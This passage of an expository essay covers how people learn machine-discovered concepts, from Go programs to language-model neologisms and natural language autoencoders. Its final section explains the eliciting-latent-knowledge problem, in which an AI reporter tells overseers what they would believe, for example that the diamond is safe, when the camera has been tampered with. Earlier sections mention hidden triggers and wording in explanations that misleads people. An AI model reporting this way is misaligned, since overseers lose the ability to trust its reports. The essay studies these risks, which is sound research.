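In the exploratory analysis of people who had started well, those given the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on new circuits than those given the models'. Ai and colleagues suspect that the models' explanations contained more than learners could take in. But this subgroup had only 56 people, and the researchers chose the split after the main analysis had found nothing. The models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so newer models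 might write better explanations. Cho and colleagues' tutoring trial had a more encouraging result for guidance written by a model.

The strategy in the circuit trial was also familiar to anyone who has guessed a number by asking whether it is above or below 50. The null result is therefore a reason for caution about long explanations, but it provides little evidence about concepts that people lack.

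### Tutors, flowcharts and tips

Computers can also find better planning strategies than people normally use. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022), Frederick Callaway and colleagues used a game in which players choose a route and can pay to see the hidden reward at any point along it. The computer calculated which rewards were worth looking at.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a player must choose between two routes. Each begins with a gain or loss of 2 points and ends with a gain or loss of 50, with gains and losses equally likely. A player who looks at one ending will take that route if the ending is good and the other route if it is bad, which gains 25 points on average. Looking at one of the first steps instead gains only 1 point on average. The best strategy is therefore to look at the endings first, although many people naturally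 plan from the beginning.

The automatic tutor gave people feedback on each decision about where to look as they practised. After a poor choice, it made them wait and showed them the computed strategy's choice. People who practised with the tutor improved more than those who had conventional training. Their advantage remained after a delay and carried over to a harder task.

A strategy like "look at the endings first" might be easy to explain in words. Julian Skirzyński, Frederic Becker and Falk Lieder tested descriptions of strategies in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (2021). Their program turned computed strategies into simple rules, which people received as flowcharts. The flowcharts improved people's planning in three kinds of problem, and worked better than training people with feedback on their performance. In 2022, Becker and colleagues found that step-by-step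 instructions in ordinary language were easier to understand than the earlier descriptions. Automatically generated instructions also helped people plan a road trip and choose a mortgage.

These were separate trials, so they don't show whether Callaway and colleagues' tutor teaches better than a flowchart. The flowcharts and instructions were also decision aids, which people consult while they decide. People may do well with such an aid without remembering the strategy afterwards, like the students who had an engine's plan in front of them while they played chess.

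Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Park Sinchaisri reduced the lesson to a single line in *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning*, first released in 2021. Players managed a virtual kitchen, assigning tasks to workers with different skills. An algorithm compared the players' decisions with the best possible ones and looked for the short rule that would improve results most if players followed it. It considered how much each mistake worsened the results, because a common mistake may do little damage.

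In randomized experiments, these tips helped players more than tips chosen by simpler methods. Players also combined the advice with what they had learned from playing, and found other good strategies that weren't in the tip. A one-line tip can therefore help people learn strategies beyond the one it describes, provided they have a chance to practise.

| Concept | How people learned it | Learners | Result | Comparison |
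|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour adipose feature, single squares (2021) | Examples and practice; description available | 5 team members | 87–95.5% agreement with the computer | None |
| Tumour adipose feature, whole cases (2023) | Examples, discussion and practice | 2 pathologists | 90% agreement on whether it was widespread; linked to survival | None |
| Sex differences in retinas (2023) | Training session on features with descriptions | 26 ophthalmologists | From chance to well above it | Same people before training |
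| Sun damage around a lesion (2020) | Hint about where to look | 189 medical students | 32.5% to 47.3% of keratoses identified | Same people before the lesson |
| Features of mugshots (2024) | Altered faces, then names | Members of the public | Names that helped predict judges' decisions | Ratings of real mugshots |
| Relation found by a logic program (2018) | Written rule | Volunteers | People could apply the rule | Learning from examples alone |
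| Strategy for finding faults (2025) | Practice with model-written explanations | 144 people in three groups | No significant gain | Practice alone; experts' explanations |
| Planning strategy (2022) | Practice with an automatic tutor | Volunteers | Better planning, also on a harder task | Conventional training |
| Kitchen strategy (2021) | One-line tip and practice | Volunteers | Better performance | Other ways of choosing a tip |

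Most of these discoveries were new uses for familiar concepts. People already had words for fat, blood vessels, sun damage and grooming, but they didn't know that these things mattered or hadn't thought to look for them. That may be common among machine discoveries, or it may reflect which ones researchers chose to teach. Wulczyn and Liu say that the tumour adipose feature stood out partly because it looked distinctive. Features that people couldn't see or describe would have been much less attractive to test in a trial. The cancer network may well have used some, since even all 200 groups of squares together left 20% to 27% of the variation in its risk scores unexplained.

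## What players learned from Go and chess programs

Since 2017, professional Go players have trained with programs stronger than any human. These programs recommend moves, estimate each side's chance of winning and show how play might continue, but give no reasons. Unlike researchers who run a teaching trial, the players couldn't pick a discovery that people knew how to describe. Go players keep thorough records of their games, so researchers can check whether the professionals improved without explanations.

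### How much professional Go improved

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They had KataGo choose its own move in each position and compared it with the player's:

decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

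KataGo estimates each move's chance of winning. If it gives its own move a 55% chance and the player's move 52%, the player scores 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move that made a game different from every earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that became new at move 10 scored 50.

The quality of Go players' decisions changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs. Novelty had been falling, since every recorded game makes it harder to play something new, but it jumped at about the same time. New moves also improved. Before the programs, they lowered a player's chance of winning by 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did, and afterwards by only 0.09 points more.

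Choi, Kang and colleagues found a similar improvement in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), using another program, Leela Zero, to judge the first 30 moves of 24,973 games. Before the first superhuman program became publicly available in February 2017, the average professional move gave the player a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's choice would have. Afterwards this gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 31%. Professionals had not improved after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program weaker than they were, so extra practice against a computer was probably not enough to improve their play.

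Both studies use a program to rate play, so players might score better just by playing more like a program. But younger players, who improved more than older ones, also raised their share of wins against them from 53.1% to 58.5%, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

### Memorised openings

Professionals could have achieved much of this by memorizing a program's openings. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation. When they removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed improvement. Play also improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the database, as if they had been played before 2016. Novelty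 still rose, so players weren't just repeating those games.

These tests make it unlikely that players had only memorised whole openings, but players can also memorise sequences for part of the board. A sequence learned for one corner is useful even if the other three corners look different from any earlier game. Players could also have memorised a program's second-choice moves, or its answers to an opponent's common mistakes.

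Go players call the standard corner sequences joseki, and both sides normally regard them as fair. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. One sequence that professionals had almost never played soon accounted for 18.7% of the total. The four most common sequences together rose from between 8% and 13% of the total to as much as 37%. Players also spent less time on these moves and more on later ones, as they would if they had prepared the sequences at home.

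The strongest players changed their corner play most. Choi and colleagues argue that because the programs don't explain their moves, players need expertise to understand what should follow. Strong players may also have more reason to prepare thoroughly. In the researchers' other study, weaker professionals' moves improved slightly more than those of the strongest, so adopting more of a program's sequences does not necessarily mean learning more from it.

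That other study, by Choi and colleagues, handles memorisation less well. It treats more frequent agreement with the program's first choice as a sign of learning, but memorising the program's moves would also raise agreement. Younger players gained 0.203 points per move more than older players over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. So about two thirds of their total extra gain came in the first 30 moves, where preparation helps most.

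The apparent size of the change also depends on what researchers measure. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games that people played against each other from 1600 to 2024 and found that the programs had only a modest, short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves. Its main measures use the first two moves, which may stay the same even if the corner sequences that follow change completely.

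Players can also change their moves without understanding why. Beheim describes a move that was increasingly popular in the early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen called it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. They may defer to a program's evaluation in the same way.

### Seeing the moves or seeing the evaluations

AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it played. Free programs such as Leela Zero, released in October 2017, could display several candidate moves for any position, with a winning chance and a likely continuation for each. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used the 19 months between AlphaGo's match and that release to separate the effect of seeing an AI's moves from the effect of seeing its analysis. Their data covered 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals.

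The players' moves hardly improved while they had only AlphaGo's games to study. They improved clearly once the free programs became available, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. The researchers did not exclude memorised openings from their analysis, so memorisation could account for much of this gain.

Professionals doing South Korea's compulsory military service provide a test of whether access to the programs mattered, because they had little chance to use them. These players did not improve. After the free programs arrived, players with access gained 0.28 percentage points per move relative to the conscripts. In the earlier period the difference was 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. However, the margins of error for the two periods overlap, and conscripts also missed their colleagues' conversations about the new moves.

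Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the programs' "reasoning processes" and that explanations are therefore important. But the programs displayed only numbers and sequences of moves, not the reasons a move was good. Using them was closer to practice with feedback, since a player could try an idea and immediately see how it changed the program's evaluation. A player could also analyze thousands of positions with a program, whereas AlphaGo's published games were a small, fixed set of examples. The result could therefore be due to more examples, better feedback or more time to learn.

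Shin Jin-seo, then the world's top-ranked player, described this way of learning in interviews that Choi and colleagues quote. He counts a move as an error if it lowers the winning chance from 60% to 40%, and as a critical mistake if it lowers it from 80% to 20%. Players used to replay their games together and discuss which moves were wrong, but he said the programs had made this "almost meaningless".

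### A change of style without a clear concept

The middle of the game would have changed little if players had learned only openings. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call strategic tension in the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many undecided parts of the board depend on each other, so a move in one affects several others.

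To measure tension, the researchers had KataGo predict who would own each part of the board at the end of the game, then added a stone at a random point and saw which predictions changed together. From this they built a network of groups of stones and disputed areas, with stronger links between parts that affected each other more. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. For example, two parts joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and three parts all linked to each other at that strength have a tension of 2.

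Professionals' games after 2016 had more tension than earlier ones and came close to those of Leela Zero. But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match. Cerioli and colleagues note that this coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs are a doubtful explanation because they were weaker than professionals. The trend therefore doesn't fully support the study's title, although tension did peak in the years just after AlphaGo.

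The measure also can't show what players learned. Games of random moves have even more tension, and so do beginners' games, because beginners get into so many local fights. A professional might have learned a general idea about keeping several fights unresolved, or many smaller lessons that happen to have this effect. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says top players have not yet deduced the general principles behind the programs' moves.

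According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, Shin Jin-seo now chooses the same move as a program over 37% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether he shares the program's concepts, because two players can choose the same move for different reasons, and a player who understands an idea may still miscalculate and choose another move.

### The march of the rook's pawn

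In chess, AlphaZero had an easily noticed habit of pushing the rook's pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board, towards the opponent's castled king. If the pawn gets close enough, it takes away squares the king might need and can remain a danger for the rest of the game.

ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* reports that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, named AlphaZero as an inspiration for his play in 2019. A blog post, *how alphazero az and top grandmasters use the h pawn*, describes a game from that year in which Carlsen advanced the h-pawn to get a clear advantage, though the game was drawn. In *AlphaZero at the Candidates 2020*, another blogger, vinniethepooh, found the same idea in games by four of the players competing to challenge Carlsen for the title.

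Enthusiasts chose these examples and didn't count how often players had advanced the pawn before AlphaZero. vinniethepooh acknowledges that many had done so, but describes a recent surge. Players may have learned from the programs to use a familiar plan more often, and in positions where they once thought it too risky.

The words for this idea came after AlphaZero's games, but it is unclear whether they came before or after the surge. *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Sadler and Natasha Regan, sorts AlphaZero's play into themes and calls one of them "the march of the rook's pawn". Top players could study some of AlphaZero's games from December 2017, before they had this label, but the book was available by the 2020 tournament. Some players now also call the pawn a "thorn pawn" when it gets stuck near the enemy king.

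Such names help players find and discuss examples but, as with "shoulder hit" for move 37, a player can't learn from the name alone when to try the idea. The book uses annotated games to show this, so its readers get explanations and examples together. Nobody has compared these readers with players who had only the games or only the explanations.

### Passing a discovery down a chain of people

A discovery that one player learns from a program may disappear if others can't learn it from that player. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines.

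Players made ten moves through a network of linked nodes, and each move won or lost them points. The obvious strategy was to take the best reward available each time, which could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A better strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network with rewards of 400, which could earn up to (7 × 400) − (3 × 50) = 2,650 points. The machines also learned the obvious strategy first, but found the better one with more training.

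From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without being told whether that player was a machine. They watched the player's solutions to four networks, copied each one and then tried the same network themselves. They then solved four new networks, and the next generation could watch those solutions. The networks kept changing, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route.

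Only one of the 600 people in the populations without machines discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of these 15 populations. Players in the populations with machines outscored those in the others by an average of 405 points in the second generation and 229 points in the last.

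The researchers used a computer simulation to explore what determines whether a discovery survives. The discovery had to be hard enough that people rarely found it themselves but easy enough for them to learn from each other, and learners had to choose successful teachers. When simulated learners chose teachers at random, adding machines made no lasting difference. In pilot experiments, real people found simple strategies without a machine, while strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to pass on. The simulation makes these conditions plausible but doesn't show why six particular populations lost the strategy.

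Players also wrote down how they approached the task. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of players in the populations with machines mentioned deliberately accepting losses, although nobody had told them to. They described the strategy after seeing it demonstrated. It was much easier to describe than many of AlphaZero's ideas, since "take the early losses to reach the big rewards" covers most of it.

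The next generation never saw these notes. If some populations had received the notes, others the demonstrations and others both, the experiment could have shown whether reading a sentence about the strategy would have helped people learn it faster, or kept it from dying out in the populations that lost it.

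## How well language models can put their own concepts into words

A language model can produce a description of what it has learned, whereas a chess engine produces only moves and numbers, which people have to put into words themselves. Researchers have tried giving a model a new word and asking what the word means, and they have trained other models to turn activations into English. In both cases it is hard to check that the description is true and that it means the same to a person as to a model.

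### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and they expect the gap to widen as machines become more capable. They compare lacking a word for a machine's concept to having to describe a house every time you mention one. Words are also much easier to combine than paragraphs are, as when "house" becomes part of "houseboat" and "courthouse".

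They also think that useful words have the right amount of detail. People would rarely need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. A complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed, like the word for the chairs. The remark that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is too vague to predict a move.

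But as with "velm", the word alone doesn't teach anyone the concept. One of Hewitt and colleagues' examples is the Dutch "gezelligheid", a kind of cosy, sociable warmth. That gloss gives an English speaker the rough idea, but she would probably need to spend some evenings with Dutch friends to know when to use the word. If a word names a concept that only a machine has, the machine might be the only one that can use it fluently.

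Teaching a new word to a model is easier than teaching it to a person, because a model can learn from thousands of examples. Researchers can then ask the model to explain the word.

### Training a word and asking what it means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to the model and trained only the numbers in its embedding.

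For example, to teach a model a new word for one-sentence answers, the researchers added "Give me a … answer" to 700 questions, with the new word in the gap. They paired each question with a one-sentence answer and one of the model's usual long answers. The new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for a neutral word, such as "accurate", and training adjusted it until the new word made the model favour the short answers. None of the examples defined the new word.

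The researchers then asked the model for synonyms of the word or for a description of it. To test a reply, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured how the model's answers changed:

share of the gap closed = (score with the reply − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

The test covered seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and incorrect answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap, long descriptions closed 83%, and the best single synonym closed 39%. The results varied a lot between concepts. For single-sentence answers, the description and the word both closed 98%. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the description closed only 32%, compared with 103% for the word.

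A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped write the long descriptions. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the answers into an instruction. Gemini could sometimes have worked out the concept from the style of Gemma's answers rather than their content. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma may have used more often in its answers.

A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The description of incorrect answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, and to make spelling mistakes. It closed 127% of the gap, so the answers were even worse than the training examples. But a person who read it would expect gibberish, when the concept was simply a wrong answer.

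People already have words for all seven concepts. The one closest to a machine-only concept is that of answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to its usual ones, which depends on Gemini's internal calculations. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request contained the trained word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. For short answers, the five examples did better than the word, by 92% to 74%. The comparison favours the words because they were trained on far more than five examples. It also measured only how well the word controlled Gemma's answers, so it doesn't show whether Gemma could have explained the concept to a person.

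### Words that mean something else to a model

In an early, informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers. One was "lack", which they first took for a mistake. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

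When the researchers asked Gemma for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, it listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, the newly trained word produces the same terse tone, but asking for a single-sentence answer doesn't. So "lack" seems to have captured something about the trained word that the researchers' description missed.

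Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They found weaker examples for other concepts. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery, and asking for a "tiny" one closed 24% for incorrect answers. "Record", another of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word, had no effect, so putting an odd word in the request alone doesn't produce the effect.

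If a model's description contains words like these, a person could read it as ordinary English and misunderstand it, while another model would respond as intended. A test in which a model uses the description would not reveal the problem. Unlike the private codes that Milli and colleagues' networks developed, "lack" also worked on a second model, so testing the description on a different model is not a complete safeguard. But both models came from Google and may have learned from similar data.

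The researchers judged for themselves which synonyms would seem odd to people. Some readers might guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out, but the experiment did not test this. To establish that a synonym is machine-only, researchers would have to ask people what kind of answer they would expect from it.

### Turning activations into English

Neologism learning requires a researcher to choose a concept first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that doesn't require this choice. The researchers trained one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

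Both models begin as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the earlier layers of the original model, sees the passages but not the activation, and produces a list of numbers. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training tries to reduce

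loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting this average, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. If predicting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

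The researchers first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the two models together, which raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the next one, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and rebuilt the activation from each version. When they pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference between the two, the next line ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time.

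The method also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts mentioned the foreign language long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

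### Why 70% of the variance is not 70% of the meaning

FVE compares lists of numbers, and the reader is a modified copy of the model that produced them, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that a person reading the text would understand 70% of what the activation represents. The copy may respond to associations that a person doesn't have, as Gemma did with "lack". The loss also doesn't require readable English. When the researchers left out the initial training on summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. To prevent this, the method also penalizes a verbalizer for departing too far from the style it started with.

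Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the finished texts carried hidden information in their wording. They paraphrased the texts, shuffled the passages and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on information hidden in the choice or order of phrases. The tests are weaker evidence against machine-only synonyms, because a language model that paraphrases a text might preserve a meaning that models share and people don't.

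Two other changes, cutting the text to two or three sentences and removing contradictory statements, each lowered the FVE substantially. The researchers had expected this, since both changes remove information. But it also means that the contradictions helped the reconstructor, though they would probably just confuse a person.

Many of the statements were also false. When the model was reading about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout the joint training, and the quality of the writing declined. Broad statements about the subject were true more often than specific details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in what the verbalizer wrote for several neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one,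 but not consistently enough to show whether a particular claim was true.

The texts leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of this could come from concepts that have no words, but it could equally be fine numerical detail or information that would not fit into under 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may not be able to report the trigger, although other methods can detect it.

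### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the method has a deeper problem, because a text can contain enough information to rebuild an activation while misdescribing what the activation does.

Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately, and a false explanation can do that as well as a true one. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of those words alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only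 to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the experiment with the rabbit and the mouse doesn't answer this objection, because the model's behaviour showed what the state did, and the reconstruction score could not have shown it. They recommend using the same procedure to test explanations. A researcher would change the explanatory claim, see whether the rebuilt activation changes, and then check whether the difference alters the model's behaviour as the claim predicts. Their argument shows that a good score doesn't guarantee a true explanation, but it doesn't show how often the explanations are false.

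*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor rebuilds an activation more accurately from a true text than from a false one. It used Anthropic's published verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the alternatives described other conversations, the activation rebuilt from the right text was closer to the original in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same text with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the right text gave the closer activation only 60% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing.

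The reconstructor was also more sensitive to wording than to truth. A false claim increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the original by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a text about another conversation by nearly 24 degrees. The score therefore hardly helps a person decide whether "trademark" or "copyright" is right, even though she would notice the difference at once.

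Denamganaï's experiment treated the verbalizer's text as true, although such texts contain many false claims, so in some comparisons both versions may have been wrong. All the altered claims were about the conversation itself, which anyone could check by reading it. The experiment didn't test claims about what a model is planning, which would be harder to check.

### What the texts add to asking the model

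Even if the verbalizer's texts are unreliable in detail, they may contain information that is missing from a model's answers to direct questions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* with the open model Qwen3-8B. They asked it to estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, or the native language of a person who wrote an essay in English. They gave the model either the document or only the verbalizer's texts for four to eight points in it. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording the model was more accurate with the verbalizer's texts than with the document.

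So the model's activations contained information that it couldn't use well when answering directly, and the verbalizer put some of it into words. But people already have words for ages, historical periods and languages. The result also doesn't show what a person would have learned from the texts, because the reader was again a language model.

The verbalizer was less successful at explaining what caused a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark next to a wrong answer, then checked whether its answer changed when they removed the mark. A second model predicted from the verbalizer's text whether the mark had caused the mistake. Its accuracy improved early in training but not afterwards, and changes to the method didn't help. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

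Longer training could make the texts less useful. All the evaluations improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions continued to improve, but the texts became worse at revealing when a book was written and which techniques the model might have used to solve a mathematical problem. Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims and penalizing it for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the texts more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague.

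### Reading the activation or guessing the text

A verbalizer might also do well by working out which words the model had just read and commenting on them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this on earlier methods. The researchers recovered the input text from the activations and gave it to an ordinary language model to interpret. On half of the tasks in one collection, this worked as well as verbalizing the activations, and the input text could partly explain the results on the other half.

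A harder test uses models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "ship", without saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers made for the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested. The hints in the text might have helped, since a clever reader could guess the word from them.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found a way to rule out such hints. They gave the same text to a model with a secret word and to the original model, subtracted one activation from the other, and verbalized the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text was the same for every secret, so the verbalizer could not have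 worked out the word from the text.

They also tested whether verbalizers' texts reflect arithmetic on activations. In the classic example, king − man + woman should give something close to "queen". They built about 30,000 such combinations from pairs of related words, such as cities and their states. The texts named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word.

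The verbalizers can therefore describe activations that no single text produced, which would be useful for studying an unfamiliar direction in a network. But every combination in this experiment was meant to produce an existing word. The experiment doesn't show whether a verbalizer would describe a direction that English has no word for well, or just name the nearest familiar concept.

### Labels and examples for single features

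A more established way to study activations starts with examples. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the texts or images that activate it most, and a person or a language model writes a label for what those examples have in common.

The label can leave out part of the concept. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) labelled single units of image networks in a similar way, and its label for a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. In *ConceptViz* (2025), someone exploring features related to superheroes found one that responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules, so "hero" would have been a natural but misleading label.

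A label can also fit the known examples but fail on new ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight features whose labels scored over 0.9 on a standard automatic test. When a language model wrote new passages to match the labels, none of the passages activated the features. In three cases, the way the passages began may have caused this. The other labels were probably too broad, like a description of velm pears that also fits thousands of sound pears.

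Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, directly compared descriptions of features with example images. They tested 1,000 features in each of eight combinations of image collection and network. The collections were two sets of bird images, one of cars, and ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs. For each feature, they chose pairs of similar images that activated it to very different degrees, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the image with the higher activation. The model received either the images that activated the feature most or a description it had written earlier from those images. The table shows the average percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

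| What the model received | Birds and cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 60.6 | 72.6 |
| Images with high activation | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| Images with high and with low activation | 70.6 | 75.2 |

Examples did better than descriptions in all eight combinations. The advantage was under one percentage point on ImageNet and four points on birds and cars. Features that separate similar birds probably depend on fine details of pattern and colour, which are harder to put into words than the difference between a dog and a boat. Gu and colleagues say that many of these features are hard for people to describe.

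Adding low-activation images helped more than switching from a description to images. This agrees with the melanoma studies, where people benefited from seeing harmless moles as well as dangerous ones. However, the model wrote its descriptions from high-activation images alone. Descriptions based on both kinds of image might have included more about what the feature excludes and narrowed the gap.

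The learner in this experiment was a language model, and people might do better or worse with the same material. *C²R* (2026) gives some support for using models as stand-ins for people. Three people read explanations of 30 features in a language model and predicted when each feature would be active. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. This figure may overstate the agreement if most of the cases had an obvious answer. The correlation between the scores that the people and the model gave the explanations was lower, at 0.74.

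That study concerned text, and it is less clear how to measure whether people will understand image features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the automatic test of labels to images and checked it in a user study. They found that the standard measures of interpretability correlated neither with this test nor with each other, so a good score on one of the standard measures is weak evidence that a person could learn the concept.

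People can take the same kind of test as GPT-5.6-Terra. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw images that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. To compare labels with examples, researchers could give some people a written description instead. The result could differ from the model's in either direction. A model can compare a dozen bird photographs in detail, while a person may lose track after a few and prefer a sentence about where to look. But a person may also immediately see a difference in plumage that neither they nor the model can describe.

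## What honesty and oversight can demand of an AI with concepts people lack

A person can find a description of a machine's concept convincing even if it is false. This matters most for an overseer, a person or body responsible for checking an AI system's conduct and able to correct it. Overseers depend on the AI's reports about things they can't see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) that it is hard to train an AI to report such things honestly, even when people have all the words they need.

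### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. But in some plans the footage shows a diamond only because someone has tampered with the camera or left a fake diamond. The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering or the fake, because otherwise it could not have predicted the footage. The problem is how to get the AI to report what it knows.

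An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest in difficult ones. Two very different reporters would pass this training. One is a direct translator, which works out what is happening from the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. The other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

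In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training can't separate them. They differ only when a thief is good enough to make the camera show the diamond still in place, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people sometimes make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator scores better than the other reporter because it copies them.

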